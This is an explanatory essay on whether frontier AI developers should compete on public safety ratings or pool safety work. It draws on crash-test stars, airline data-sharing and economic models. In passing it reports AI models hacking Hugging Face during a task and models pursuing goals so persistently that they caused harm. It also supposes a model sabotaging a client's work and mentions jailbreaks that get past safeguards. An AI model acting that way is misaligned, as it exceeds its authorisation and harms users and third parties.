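# Should AI developers compete on public safety ratings or pool their safety work?

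## What do competing on safety and pooling safety mean?

Companies that sell risky products can compete on safety or share their safety work with rivals. Car makers compete by advertising the star ratings their vehicles earn in crash tests. Airlines almost never claim to be safer than one another, and many pool their safety data. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, do some of both and haven't settled on either approach.

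In the United States, the car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), awards the stars. Its *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines* encourage advertisers to quote a car's overall score and allow some comparisons with rival models, but rule out words such as "safest" and "perfect". If a company misstates a rating, NHTSA may post a warning beside that company's cars on its website.

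By contrast, the economist Savage observed in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines usually do not even allude in their advertising to how their safety record compares with a rival's, and that people regard it as "somewhat unseemly" for an airline to advertise a lower crash rate. Voss (2010), then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety body, wrote in *Gentlemen's Agreement* that airlines had always had an understanding that they would not speak ill of each other's safety efforts.

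### Information, audience and consequences

Three questions separate the two arrangements. What information does anyone produce about safety? Who sees it? And what follows from a bad result?

Producers compete on safety when someone publishes a safety rating, a score or grade that lets outsiders compare them or their products, and a bad rating loses them customers or harms their reputation. The American crash-test programme is a close example. NHTSA puts new cars through frontal, side and rollover tests and rates them from one to five stars. It says the programme is meant to help buyers compare cars and to give manufacturers a reason to improve them beyond what federal standards require. A car with few stars can stay on sale if it meets those standards. The pressure to improve comes from customers who buy a different car, so it depends on customers noticing the stars and caring about them.

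Pooling means that rivals share safety data, methods or incident reports, usually under confidentiality agreements. The information often concerns things that went wrong, or nearly did, inside each company. Participants see some version of it, but the public mostly does not, and a bad result leads to study and advice. The American example is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the aviation industry and its US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched in 2007. Airlines volunteer safety reports and data from flight recorders. The MITRE Corporation, which helps run the system, prevents companies from directly accessing each other's records. Each airline receives the findings of joint studies and a comparison of its own figures with an anonymous industry norm. The founding principles of ASIAS prohibit using the information to punish anyone.

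So an airline in this pool opens its files to an intermediary it trusts rather than directly to its competitors, who learn what the combined data show.

The pool is designed to keep some information secret. In 2025 the FAA proposed to protect from public disclosure the information that companies volunteer to the team overseeing this work. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order* (2025) explains that companies will be reluctant to share sensitive safety information if the public might obtain it. The protection would not cover possible crimes, intentional falsification or reckless conduct. No regulation requires companies to adopt the remedies that come out of the pool, so they have wide discretion over whether to do so.

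This creates some conflict between the two arrangements. A company has little reason to voluntarily report a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) if the report will lower its public score. The conflict is weaker when a rating is based on tests that outsiders can run without confidential information from the company, as when NHTSA crash-tests a car.

### Levels, knowledge and floors

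The claim that airlines "do not compete on safety" conflates several things. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group that industry, labour and government bodies formed in 1997, decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly. A company could make either decision without the other. A company's level of safety (how unlikely its product is to hurt someone) also differs from its safety knowledge (what it has learned about preventing harm). Two airlines can share everything they know about risky landings while one spends far more on training its pilots.

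It is hard to tell whether airlines' safety levels differ. Voss wrote that many leading airlines went far beyond the legal minimum, and that a competitor doing only the minimum could undercut them on cost. Savage reports that statistical comparisons usually find no distinguishable difference between similar airlines in the same region. Both could be right, because crashes are so rare that a difference in effort might not show up in the record for years.

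A safety floor is a minimum standard that every producer must meet, whatever its rating. For American cars, the federal safety standards are the floor, and the star ratings rank performance above it. Industry bodies can also set floors. Voss points out that airlines must pass a safety audit to join their international trade association. A floor removes the worst options from the market but does not help buyers choose among the rest. Savage notes that a binding minimum can also raise prices and leave some travellers unable to afford to fly.

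Writers on AI tend to use the word "cooperation" to cover all of this. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses it mainly to mean keeping standards up. In this sense, developers cooperate when they take proper precautions while still competing, and each is more likely to do so if it trusts the others to do the same. Joint research is only one of the four strategies the article proposes for achieving this cooperation.

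Volvo has shared its safety work and competed on safety, all while subject to common rules. It introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and, according to *Introduction and Background*, a chapter published by Springer, waived its patent, which let other manufacturers fit the belt too. Sixty years later, Volvo Cars opened a digital library of its safety knowledge and urged the whole industry to use it. The company still competes on safety. When its electric EX90 earned five stars from Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, Volvo Cars presented the result as the latest example of its leadership in safety. In *Safety. For Life*, it tells buyers that its own standard goes beyond what regulations require.

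The belt eventually became part of the minimum standard, but slowly. Some countries did not require people in front seats to wear one until the mid-to-late 1980s. By then rivals had been free to copy the design for decades, and the same chapter describes its spread and its acceptance by customers as "amazingly slow".

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

Frontier developers are companies that build frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of what anyone knows about the safety of their products comes from evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Whether a high score is good or bad news depends on what the test measures. A model that scores high on a test of hacking ability is more dangerous, while one that scores high on a test of refusing to help hackers is safer.

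Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, lists the main ones: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past safeguards. Testing safeguards is separate from testing a model's abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute describes doing both in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Methods for testing safeguards are still unsettled. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, or to compare them across models.

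A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual parts. The developer names the main risks, sets thresholds of ability that call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards, and tests whether a model has reached one. For example, OpenAI said at the start of September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

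Developers began to publish frontier AI safety policies in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and METR counted twelve companies that had published a policy. These policies don't guarantee a minimum level of safety, because each developer writes its own and can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds.

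Developers usually release a new model with a report, often called a "system card" or "model card", that describes the model's abilities, evaluations and safeguards. These reports are hard to use for comparing companies because developers choose which tests to include. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that the safety results developers reported came from a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests. It cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used in evaluations of the leading models by March 2024. Those numbers are old for this field, but in July 2026 FAR.AI was still objecting that developers described their safeguards in their own terms and usually compared a new model only with its predecessor.

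### What "safety" covers

For frontier AI, safety covers at least misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is when a person deliberately gets a model's help with something harmful, such as a chemical, biological or cyber attack. An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Loss of control is when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. The line between an accident and a loss of control is blurred, and the Hugging Face break-in could probably count as either.

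One score probably cannot cover all of this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations into a single number for how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Without the second criterion, a model that refused everything would rank first. The company calls this version a starting point. It deliberately left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. The launch article also mentions recent incidents in which models pursued a goal so persistently that they caused harm, but a test of refusals gives a buyer little evidence about that risk. A high score is evidence about misuse, but it is weak evidence about accidents and even weaker evidence about loss of control.

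The Future of Life Institute has a panel of seven experts grade companies, rather than individual models, across six areas. Among the grades behind Anthropic's overall C+ in July 2026 were a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for "existential safety", the area closest to loss of control. Someone who reads only the C+ will miss that gap. How much this matters depends on the reader. A business choosing a model to answer its customers' emails would want to look at different grades than a government worried about losing control of AI.

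Crash-test stars have a milder version of the problem. NHTSA publishes separate frontal, side and rollover ratings as well as an overall score. It also tells advertisers to compare frontal ratings or overall scores only between vehicles that have the same body style and weigh within 250 pounds of each other.

The choice between competing and pooling is a current question in late 2026 partly because several public ratings of frontier AI now exist, including those from the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and, since December 1, Artificial Analysis. Rival developers have also begun to test each other's models and announce findings together. *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the two companies evaluated each other's models in the summer of 2025. On December 5, 2026, they disclosed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026)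 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

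## When does economic theory favour competition on safety, and when pooling?

Competition on safety works best when buyers can see how safe each product is and would suffer most of the harm from an accident. The case for pooling is strongest when every company could use the same safety knowledge, and when one company's accident drives customers away from the whole industry. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, neither arrangement gives companies enough reason to be careful.

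### A buyer's choice between two sellers

Savage models a traveller who chooses between two airlines, but the reasoning fits any risky product. The buyer's net benefit from a purchase is

v − θ(1 − S) − p

Here v is what the product is worth to the buyer apart from safety. S is the probability that there is no accident, so 1 − S is the risk of one. θ (theta) is what an accident would cost the buyer in dollars, and p is the price.

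Suppose one seller is safer and charges more. Write SH and pH for the safer seller's safety and price, and SL and pL for its rival's. The buyer picks the safer seller only if

θ > (pH − pL) / (SH − SL)

If the safer product costs $10 more and lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, the right-hand side is $10 divided by 0.0001, or $100,000. A buyer who would lose $150,000 in an accident pays the extra $10 and one who would lose $50,000 doesn't, so both sellers find customers.

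If both airlines were equally safe, they would cut fares until neither made a profit. When they differ in safety, each can charge more than its costs, and in Savage's model their margins grow as the gap widens. So even when competition on safety works as intended, it doesn't make every seller safer, because one seller serves cautious buyers while another serves those who want low prices.

A seller will let safety fall only so far, because accidents cost the seller money too, in wrecked aircraft, compensation and higher insurance premiums. Spending more on prevention benefits the seller as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected accident costs. How much a seller will spend therefore depends partly on how much the law makes it pay for accidents.

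Savage gives six conditions for sellers to offer different levels of safety:

- Buyers differ in how much they value safety. In the simplest version of the model, the most cautious buyer must value it about twice as highly as the least cautious.
- Buyers know how safe each seller is.
- Buyers use that knowledge sensibly, and don't assume that accidents only happen to other people.
- Other qualities don't crowd safety out. An airline may find it easier to stand out on legroom, which passengers can check for themselves.
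- Sellers know how to produce the level of safety they are aiming for.
- Minimum standards leave sellers room to differ.

Airlines don't meet several of these conditions, as the next section explains. For AI, the doubtful conditions are that buyers and sellers know how safe the product is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that customers can't directly judge the safety of a complex model, and that developers may be overconfident about it because neural networks are hard to interpret. A published rating can help customers judge safety, but it helps developers much less unless the rater knows how to measure something they don't.

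When buyers can't see S at all, nobody pays $10 for the difference. The safer seller can't recover its costs, and in theory every seller drops to the level that minimises its own expenses. A seller can also cheat by charging the usual price while quietly cutting training or maintenance. It saves money immediately, and the accidents may not happen for years. The temptation should be greatest for companies close to bankruptcy. Savage cites a study of 35 large American airlines in which a fall in profitability from average to one standard deviation below average was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link held only for the small and medium-sized airlines in the sample.

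In real markets, quality rarely falls all the way to the bottom. Savage suggests that passengers who can't rank ordinary airlines can still recognise a "notorious" one and avoid it. If so, a rating that only identified the worst producers would repeat much of what buyers already know. To add much, it would have to distinguish average producers from good ones.

### Harm to outsiders

Even a perfect rating does not protect people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. With the same $10 price gap and 1-in-10,000 difference in risk, if an accident does $500,000 of harm, the safer product prevents $50 of expected harm for an extra $10, so it is worth having. A buyer who bore all the harm would choose it.

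If nine tenths of the harm instead falls on other people, the buyer's θ drops to $50,000 and the safer product is worth only $5 to the buyer, who still buys the riskier one after reading and understanding the rating. This buyer would switch only if the total harm from an accident exceeded $1 million, even though the safer product is worth its price to everyone together once the harm exceeds $100,000.

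Some buyers care about strangers and will pay more for safety than the formula implies. Liability law can also close the gap by making the company pay for outsiders' injuries. Askell and colleagues doubt that it would do so reliably for AI. The damage might be more than a company or its insurer could pay, or so diffuse that no court could attribute it to one developer. If a frontier model helped someone make a biological weapon, hardly any of the victims would be the developer's customers, so those customers' willingness to pay for safety is a poor guide to how much precaution is worth taking.

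### Would sellers publish their results anyway?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers will reveal their quality voluntarily. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this argument, known as "unraveling". If five sellers have products that deserve one, two, three, four and five stars, and all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average of three stars. The five-star seller loses by this, so it publishes its result. The remaining silent sellers now average two and a half stars, so the four-star seller publishes too. The three-star and two-star sellers follow for the same reason. Only the one-star seller has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can infer its rating from its silence.

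If markets worked like this, nobody would need to force companies to publish. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, including that quality has a single dimension, that disclosure is free, and that buyers notice when a seller discloses nothing and assume the worst. These assumptions often fail. When disclosure costs money, only the better sellers disclose. Hospitals with high rankings often advertise them, while average hospitals keep quiet and their patients may go on believing the hospitals are above average. Two rivals may both stay silent because a published comparison would intensify their price competition. Sellers sometimes also stay silent because disclosure would make the whole industry look bad. Cigarette makers were all reluctant to reveal the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others.

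Compulsory disclosure gives a company a reason to look less hard for problems, because it must publish whatever it finds. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. The same could happen with frontier AI, where developers do much of the testing themselves.

### Measured and unmeasured work

A rating covers only the parts of safety that someone has found a way to score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a similar problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the test.

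In the model, workers spend each hour on the task that benefits them most. If an hour of either task is equally tiring but only one task earns a bonus, they spend no time on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of the simple kind they consider pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task well.

A safety rating could do the same. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Some make its models harder to jailbreak, which a public rating measures. The others watch for dangerous behaviour when the company uses the models internally, which no outsider can score. Suppose also that overall safety equals the number of engineers on the first task multiplied by the number on the second, so a company that neglects either task has no safety. Without a rating, the developer splits the team evenly, and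 its overall safety is 5 × 5 = 25. Once the rating starts to bring in customers, the developer moves everyone to jailbreak work. Its public score doubles from 5 to 10, but its overall safety falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

No real company would go that far. The example is so extreme because the tasks compete for the same ten people. If a better rating earned enough to hire four more engineers for jailbreaks, and five stayed on internal monitoring, overall safety would rise to 9 × 5 = 45. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rewarding the measured task is more attractive when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier.

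Their result also assumes that workers do some useful work without a bonus, which is reasonable for teachers but more debatable for companies. A rating does the most damage to a developer that would otherwise have balanced its efforts well, and can do little damage to one that would have neglected both tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another worker the rest. An industry could try something similar by rating what outsiders can test and pooling what it knows about the rest. Pooling doesn't reward companies for any one number, so it gives them less reason to neglect what isn't measured. But it also does less to motivate a company that isn't trying.

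### Free riding and shared reputation

Safety knowledge is close to what economists call a public good, because one company can use a method without leaving any less of it for the others. Suppose a study of a new kind of failure would cost $6 million and save each of five companies $2 million. The study is worth doing, since the companies would gain $10 million in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $1.2 million and comes out $800,000 ahead. But a company that let the other four pay would keep the full $2 million. This is called free riding, and if enough companies try it, nobody does the study.

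Free riding mainly discourages companies from producing new knowledge. Once a company has a finding, it loses little by sharing it, unless the finding gives it an edge over its rivals. A company that competes on safety therefore has a reason to invest in safety research, but also to keep the results secret. Members of a pool share their results, but each has less reason to fund the research. A pool can reduce this problem by charging fees or by admitting only companies that contribute.

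Companies also share a reputation, which gives each of them a stake in the others' safety. Savage cites a study of airline crashes in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999. After a crash, the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months on average. Demand for the other airlines also fell temporarily, by 5%, even though some passengers presumably switched to them.

That gives a company a reason to help a careless competitor improve. It also softens the competitor's punishment, because other companies share the losses from its accidents. And it gives the whole industry a reason to hide bad news, as the cigarette makers did.

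For AI, the strength of this effect probably depends on the kind of failure. If one developer's model sabotaged a client's work, its rivals would struggle to prove that their own models were safer, because such events are rare. The client might give up on AI. But if a model keeps refusing harmless requests, the client can quickly try a rival's. Developers therefore have more to gain from pooling what they know about rare failures than about everyday ones.

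### When developers can afford to be careful

Askell and colleagues also describe a race in which the first company to release a system gains the most. One company cuts back on safety work to move faster, and its rivals do the same to keep up. They all end up with riskier systems and in much the same positions, although each would have preferred that everyone stay careful.

Five factors make developers more likely to cooperate, in the sense of staying careful while they compete: trust that others will do the same, a large shared gain if everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for one that is careless alone, and a large shared loss if everyone is careless.

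Some invented payoffs show how the factors interact. If two developers are both careful, each earns 10. If both rush, each earns 4. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the careful one earns 2. Each developer then earns more by rushing whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful gives it no reason to be careful too. If penalties cut the reward for rushing alone from 12 to 8, care becomes the better choice for any developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. If the payoff for being careful alone also rises from 2 to 3, care is the better choice when the chance of a careful rival is above one in three.

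So trust matters only after something else has reduced the gain from cheating. The examples in OpenAI's summary of the paper fit this. Electronics makers that switched to lead-free solder for the European market had little to fear from a rival that didn't, because the rival couldn't sell there. A company that departs from the USB standard gains little, because its connectors won't fit most devices. In both cases a common standard reduced the gain from cheating, and the companies didn't need to share secrets.

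Askell and colleagues think that drug companies, which also gain from being first, avoid such a race because regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe products expensive for them. They concede that their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and that latecomers do better in many industries.

### Two studies of racing

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies in such a race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more money. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players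 split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe could have a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For someone who always played Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the lowest risk and 56% of the time at both higher levels, even though the higher risks sharply reduced its expected payoff. In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict who would play Unsafe either.

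In the main analysis, the rival's last move did predict a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title, but there is only weak evidence that falling behind was the cause. The researchers looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and it applied only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. The experiment gives stronger evidence that carelessness spreads between rivals. It involved no harm to outsiders, so it can't show whether players would have been more careful with other people's safety.

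Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a danger that all competitors share. The paper models three developers, each of which decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. Each developer ignores the losses its haste imposes on the other two, so it counts only a third of the danger it adds. A racing developer will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by 33 times as much as would justify it under a rule binding all three.

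In Gan's main scenario, racing developers get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and assumed the speed of the race, so these numbers aren't forecasts. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. When one developer slows down alone in the main scenario, the risk falls only to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule's.

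The model also suggests that pooling safety research would not be enough on its own. If safety research became 25% more productive, which is roughly what successful pooling might achieve, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept to the same speed. But they respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. Gan finds something similar when every developer uses 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The risk falls to 54% if they keep racing, and to 4% if a common rule also limits their speed. The model doesn't include customers who prefer safer developers, so it can't show whether a good rating could slow anyone down.

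Another kind of sharing would slow the race in this model. If every developer immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real developers publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

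## Why do airlines not compete on safety, and has pooling made flying safer?

Airlines rarely compete on safety because passengers can't tell which large carriers are safer, and because an advertisement that mentions crashes may put people off flying altogether. Pooling has probably made flying safer, but nobody knows by how much. The risk of dying on an American airliner fell steeply in the decade after the industry began to pool its safety work, but new aircraft and regulations arrived in the same years. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, even though several databases already held records of frequent close calls there.

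### An old norm and its breaches

Companies have occasionally broken the norm against competing on safety. Airbus advertised the four engines of its A340 for long flights over water, while Boeing's rival 777 had only two. In the 1990s Kiwi International, a small American airline, advertised its "perfect safety record".

Passengers can learn almost nothing from an airline's accident-free record, even if it is true. In the late 1990s, American aviation had about two million safe flights for every major accident, according to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. At that rate, an airline with 20,000 flights a year would have a major accident about once a century. It would have a 95% chance of going five years without one, and an airline three times as dangerous would have an 86% chance.

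It isn't clear when the norm against competing on safety began. Higgins credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), while Voss wrote that airlines had always had such an understanding. The evidence favours Voss. The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, founded the group that became CAST in January 1997 with Boeing and a pilots' union. The founders wanted to coordinate the industry's separate safety programmes, and they feared that, at existing accident rates, the growth in air traffic would mean almost one wrecked airliner a week worldwide by 2016. The account by Bozin, who was the association's senior director of safety, mentions no decision to stop competing on safety. It would be odd to leave that out if airlines had been competing on safety until then.

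Talking about safety was already risky for airline marketing staff thirty years earlier. In April 1967 Pacific Air Lines ran a full-page New York Times advertisement about the fear of flying. Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn't safe* reports that the airline's vice president of marketing and its director of advertising lost their jobs within days. This was apparently because they had raised the subject so bluntly, since other airlines of the period also tried to calm nervous travellers. An early American Airlines campaign may have gone further by hinting at the mountains on other routes. Time's *Transport* describes its large advertisements for a "Low-Level Airway through Southern Sunshine to California".

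Savage gives several reasons why airlines gain little by competing on safety. Passengers can't observe the probability of a crash before they book, and they may learn that an airline is unsafe only in a crash that kills them. Service quality isn't a reliable guide to safety either. Savage cites two studies by Rhoades and Waguespack, who found no correlation between service complaints and safety problems at nine major American airlines from 1991 to 1997, but did find one at 21 regional airlines.

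Even the airlines don't know exactly how safe they are. A crash usually requires several defences to fail at once, so a carrier that spends more on training can't work out how much its risk has fallen. If it advertised itself as safer than its rivals, it would have trouble proving the claim even if it were true.

People's fear of flying gives airlines another reason not to advertise their safety. In a 1978 study of 30 common risks, which Savage also cites, people dreaded commercial aviation more than any other, including handguns and motorcycles. An airline that claimed to crash less often than its rivals would remind customers that airliners crash. Savage suggests that airlines hint at safety instead, for example by mentioning how experienced their mechanics are.

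Passengers also don't punish an airline for long after a crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), whose work Savage summarises, studied American crashes from 1960 to 1985 and found that the airline involved lost the equivalent of 10–15% of one month's demand, or about 1% of a year's. The true reaction may be somewhat stronger, because an airline may cut its fares after a crash to win passengers back. Some notorious airlines have also had to shrink or close. But if a mainstream airline loses so few passengers after a fatal crash, it would probably lose even fewer over a slightly lower safety score.

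### The 1997 study of airline rankings

In 1996 two US senators, Wyden and Ford, asked the FAA how best to inform the public about airline safety without damaging the safety system. Some people wanted the government to rank airlines on safety, as it already did on lateness and lost baggage. The FAA hired a contractor, GRA, which produced *A Report On Issues Related To Public Interest In Aviation Safety Data* (1997), drawing on the work of two academic specialists, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Clinton Oster of Indiana University. The report contains plenty of advice but makes no formal recommendations, and it was not an official FAA position.

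GRA found that flying had become much safer overall. A passenger who picked a domestic jet flight at random had a 1 in 2 million chance of dying between 1967 and 1976, and a 1 in 7 million chance in each of the next two decades. Differences between individual airlines were much harder to find. The report's analysis chapter, also titled *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, ranks eight major airlines by their passengers' risk of death over three overlapping decades. Rank 1 is the best, and an asterisk marks an airline with no deaths in that decade. GRA ordered the airlines with no deaths by number of flights.

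| Airline | 1974–83 | 1979–88 | 1984–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 1* |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1* | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2* | 7 | 7 |
| E | 4* | 2* | 2* |
| F | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 6 | 1* | 6 |
| H | 3* | 8 | 8 |

A different airline ranked first in each decade, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two. The second and third columns look alike largely because they include the same five years of crashes. The first and third have no years in common, and their ranks have a correlation of −0.57. A passenger in 1984 who chose an airline by its record over the previous ten years would, if anything, have chosen badly. With only eight airlines, though, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

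Airline E, the apparent exception, had no deaths in twenty years, but it also had fewer chances to crash. It ranked last among the airlines without deaths every time, which means it made fewer flights than the others.

GRA illustrates the problem with rolls of a die. If someone rolls a fair die six times, the chance that some number comes up at least four times is about 5%. (GRA says about 10%, but only 2,436 of the 46,656 possible sequences qualify.) Likewise, if six equally safe airlines of the same size have six crashes between them, there is about a 5% chance that one airline will have at least four. Newspapers would call that airline dangerous, although it was as safe as the others and had more crashes only by chance.

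The chance that an airline named in advance has at least four of the six crashes is below 1%. Such a record is therefore much stronger evidence against an airline that inspectors had already singled out than against one that attracted attention because of its crashes.

A dangerous airline can also look safe. Suppose two airlines each make 500,000 flights a year, and one has a major accident every two million flights on average while the other has one every million. Over ten years, the first can expect 2.5 accidents and the second 5. Yet there is a 23% chance that the second will have no more accidents than the first, in which case a regulator that ranked them by crashes would miss the doubled risk.

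Less serious events would give a ranking more data because they are more common, but Barnett found that they did not rise with the risk of death on major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996. The correlation was slightly negative for incidents (−0.10) and more so for serious accidents that killed nobody (−0.34). GRA warns against taking this result literally, which would mean that passengers should have preferred airlines with more accidents. Still, the result does not support the idea that airlines with many minor problems are the ones that go on to have fatal crashes.

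Much of the data on incidents also comes from the airlines themselves. In a safety ranking, a carrier that reported every problem would look worse than a careless one, and might eventually report less. GRA points out that the FAA also uses reports of near misses to find airports with traffic problems, and would miss those problems if airlines stopped sending the reports.

GRA did find some arguments for openness. If the FAA published its inspection results, airlines might work harder to comply with the rules. The FAA had also sometimes revealed only after a crash that it had been watching the airline more closely than usual, so the FAA looked as if it had been hiding something. Some differences in safety were also large enough to measure. Major jet airlines, for example, had lower accident rates than small commuter carriers, but this was of little use to passengers, who could seldom choose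 between the two on the same route.

The FAA published safety data rather than a ranking. By April 1997 its website had four databases, which included accidents, incidents and airlines' traffic figures, according to Congress's auditors at GAO (1997). Anyone could use them to calculate each airline's accident rate, but the rates would have all the problems that GRA had described.

### From a pilot's report to a fix

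Pooling uses much of the same information to look for hazards rather than to compare airlines. It begins with people reporting their own mistakes. In the late 1990s the FAA began setting up voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, cabin crew, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others. People who report an honest mistake aren't punished for it, but the FAA still takes legal action over intentional recklessness, flagrant violations and refusals to fix a problem.

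The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway instead of a runway in 2017, at an airport without a control tower. The pilots reported the mistake themselves and explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. Water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights. Another crew could have made the same mistake, and an inspector looking only for the rule the pilots had broken might not have found the cause.

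Flight recorders supply the second kind of information. They record thousands of measurements on every flight, and analysts use them to check ordinary flights as well as crashes. Higgins explains that if more and more planes are approaching a certain runway too fast, analysts can spot the trend before one has an accident. Recorders also capture events that pilots didn't notice or didn't report.

The reports and recordings then go into ASIAS, a shared database that MITRE helps to run. By 2018 its members included 46 scheduled airlines, and the operators supplying its data accounted for 99% of American commercial airline operations. Safety staff also meet twice a year at a closed conference called Infoshare, where they describe their problems and what they have tried. The conference started with a handful of airlines and had more than 800 participants by 2018.

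CAST decides what to do about the hazards. In the procedure Bozin describes, a team of experts reconstructs the chain of events behind a type of accident and lists the points at which someone could have broken it. A second team works out which interventions are feasible and how to introduce them. Industry and government co-chair each team, and CAST has to approve the plan. By 2018 CAST members had adopted more than 100 of these "safety enhancements", and the latest 22 came from ASIAS data.

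Airlines adopt the measures voluntarily, but under some pressure. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and can increase their surveillance of any airline that hasn't.

Terrain warnings are an example of the whole process. CAST's first team studied accidents in which pilots unknowingly flew a working aircraft into the ground, usually at night or in cloud. Such crashes were the leading cause of airline deaths worldwide between 1987 and 1996. By 2018, systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain had almost eliminated them on American passenger flights. But voluntary reports in ASIAS revealed that the alarms sometimes went off when pilots thought there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to take them less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out which conditions set off the false alarms, and CAST developed two enhancements to reduce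 them. Reports of false alarms then fell, though the FAA doesn't say by how much.

No single airline would have found this so easily, because each would have seen only a few annoying alarms and might have blamed its own pilots or equipment. A public rating could have made the problem harder to find, because an airline that recorded many terrain alarms would have looked as if it often flew too close to the ground.

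The work to prevent collisions with terrain isn't finished. USAST's *Safety Topics* (2025) describes an increase in reports of low-altitude alerts and ground-proximity warnings across the country. The increase might reflect more dangerous flying, more false alarms or just more reporting, and the safety team has asked for more information about the causes.

### How much credit does pooling deserve?

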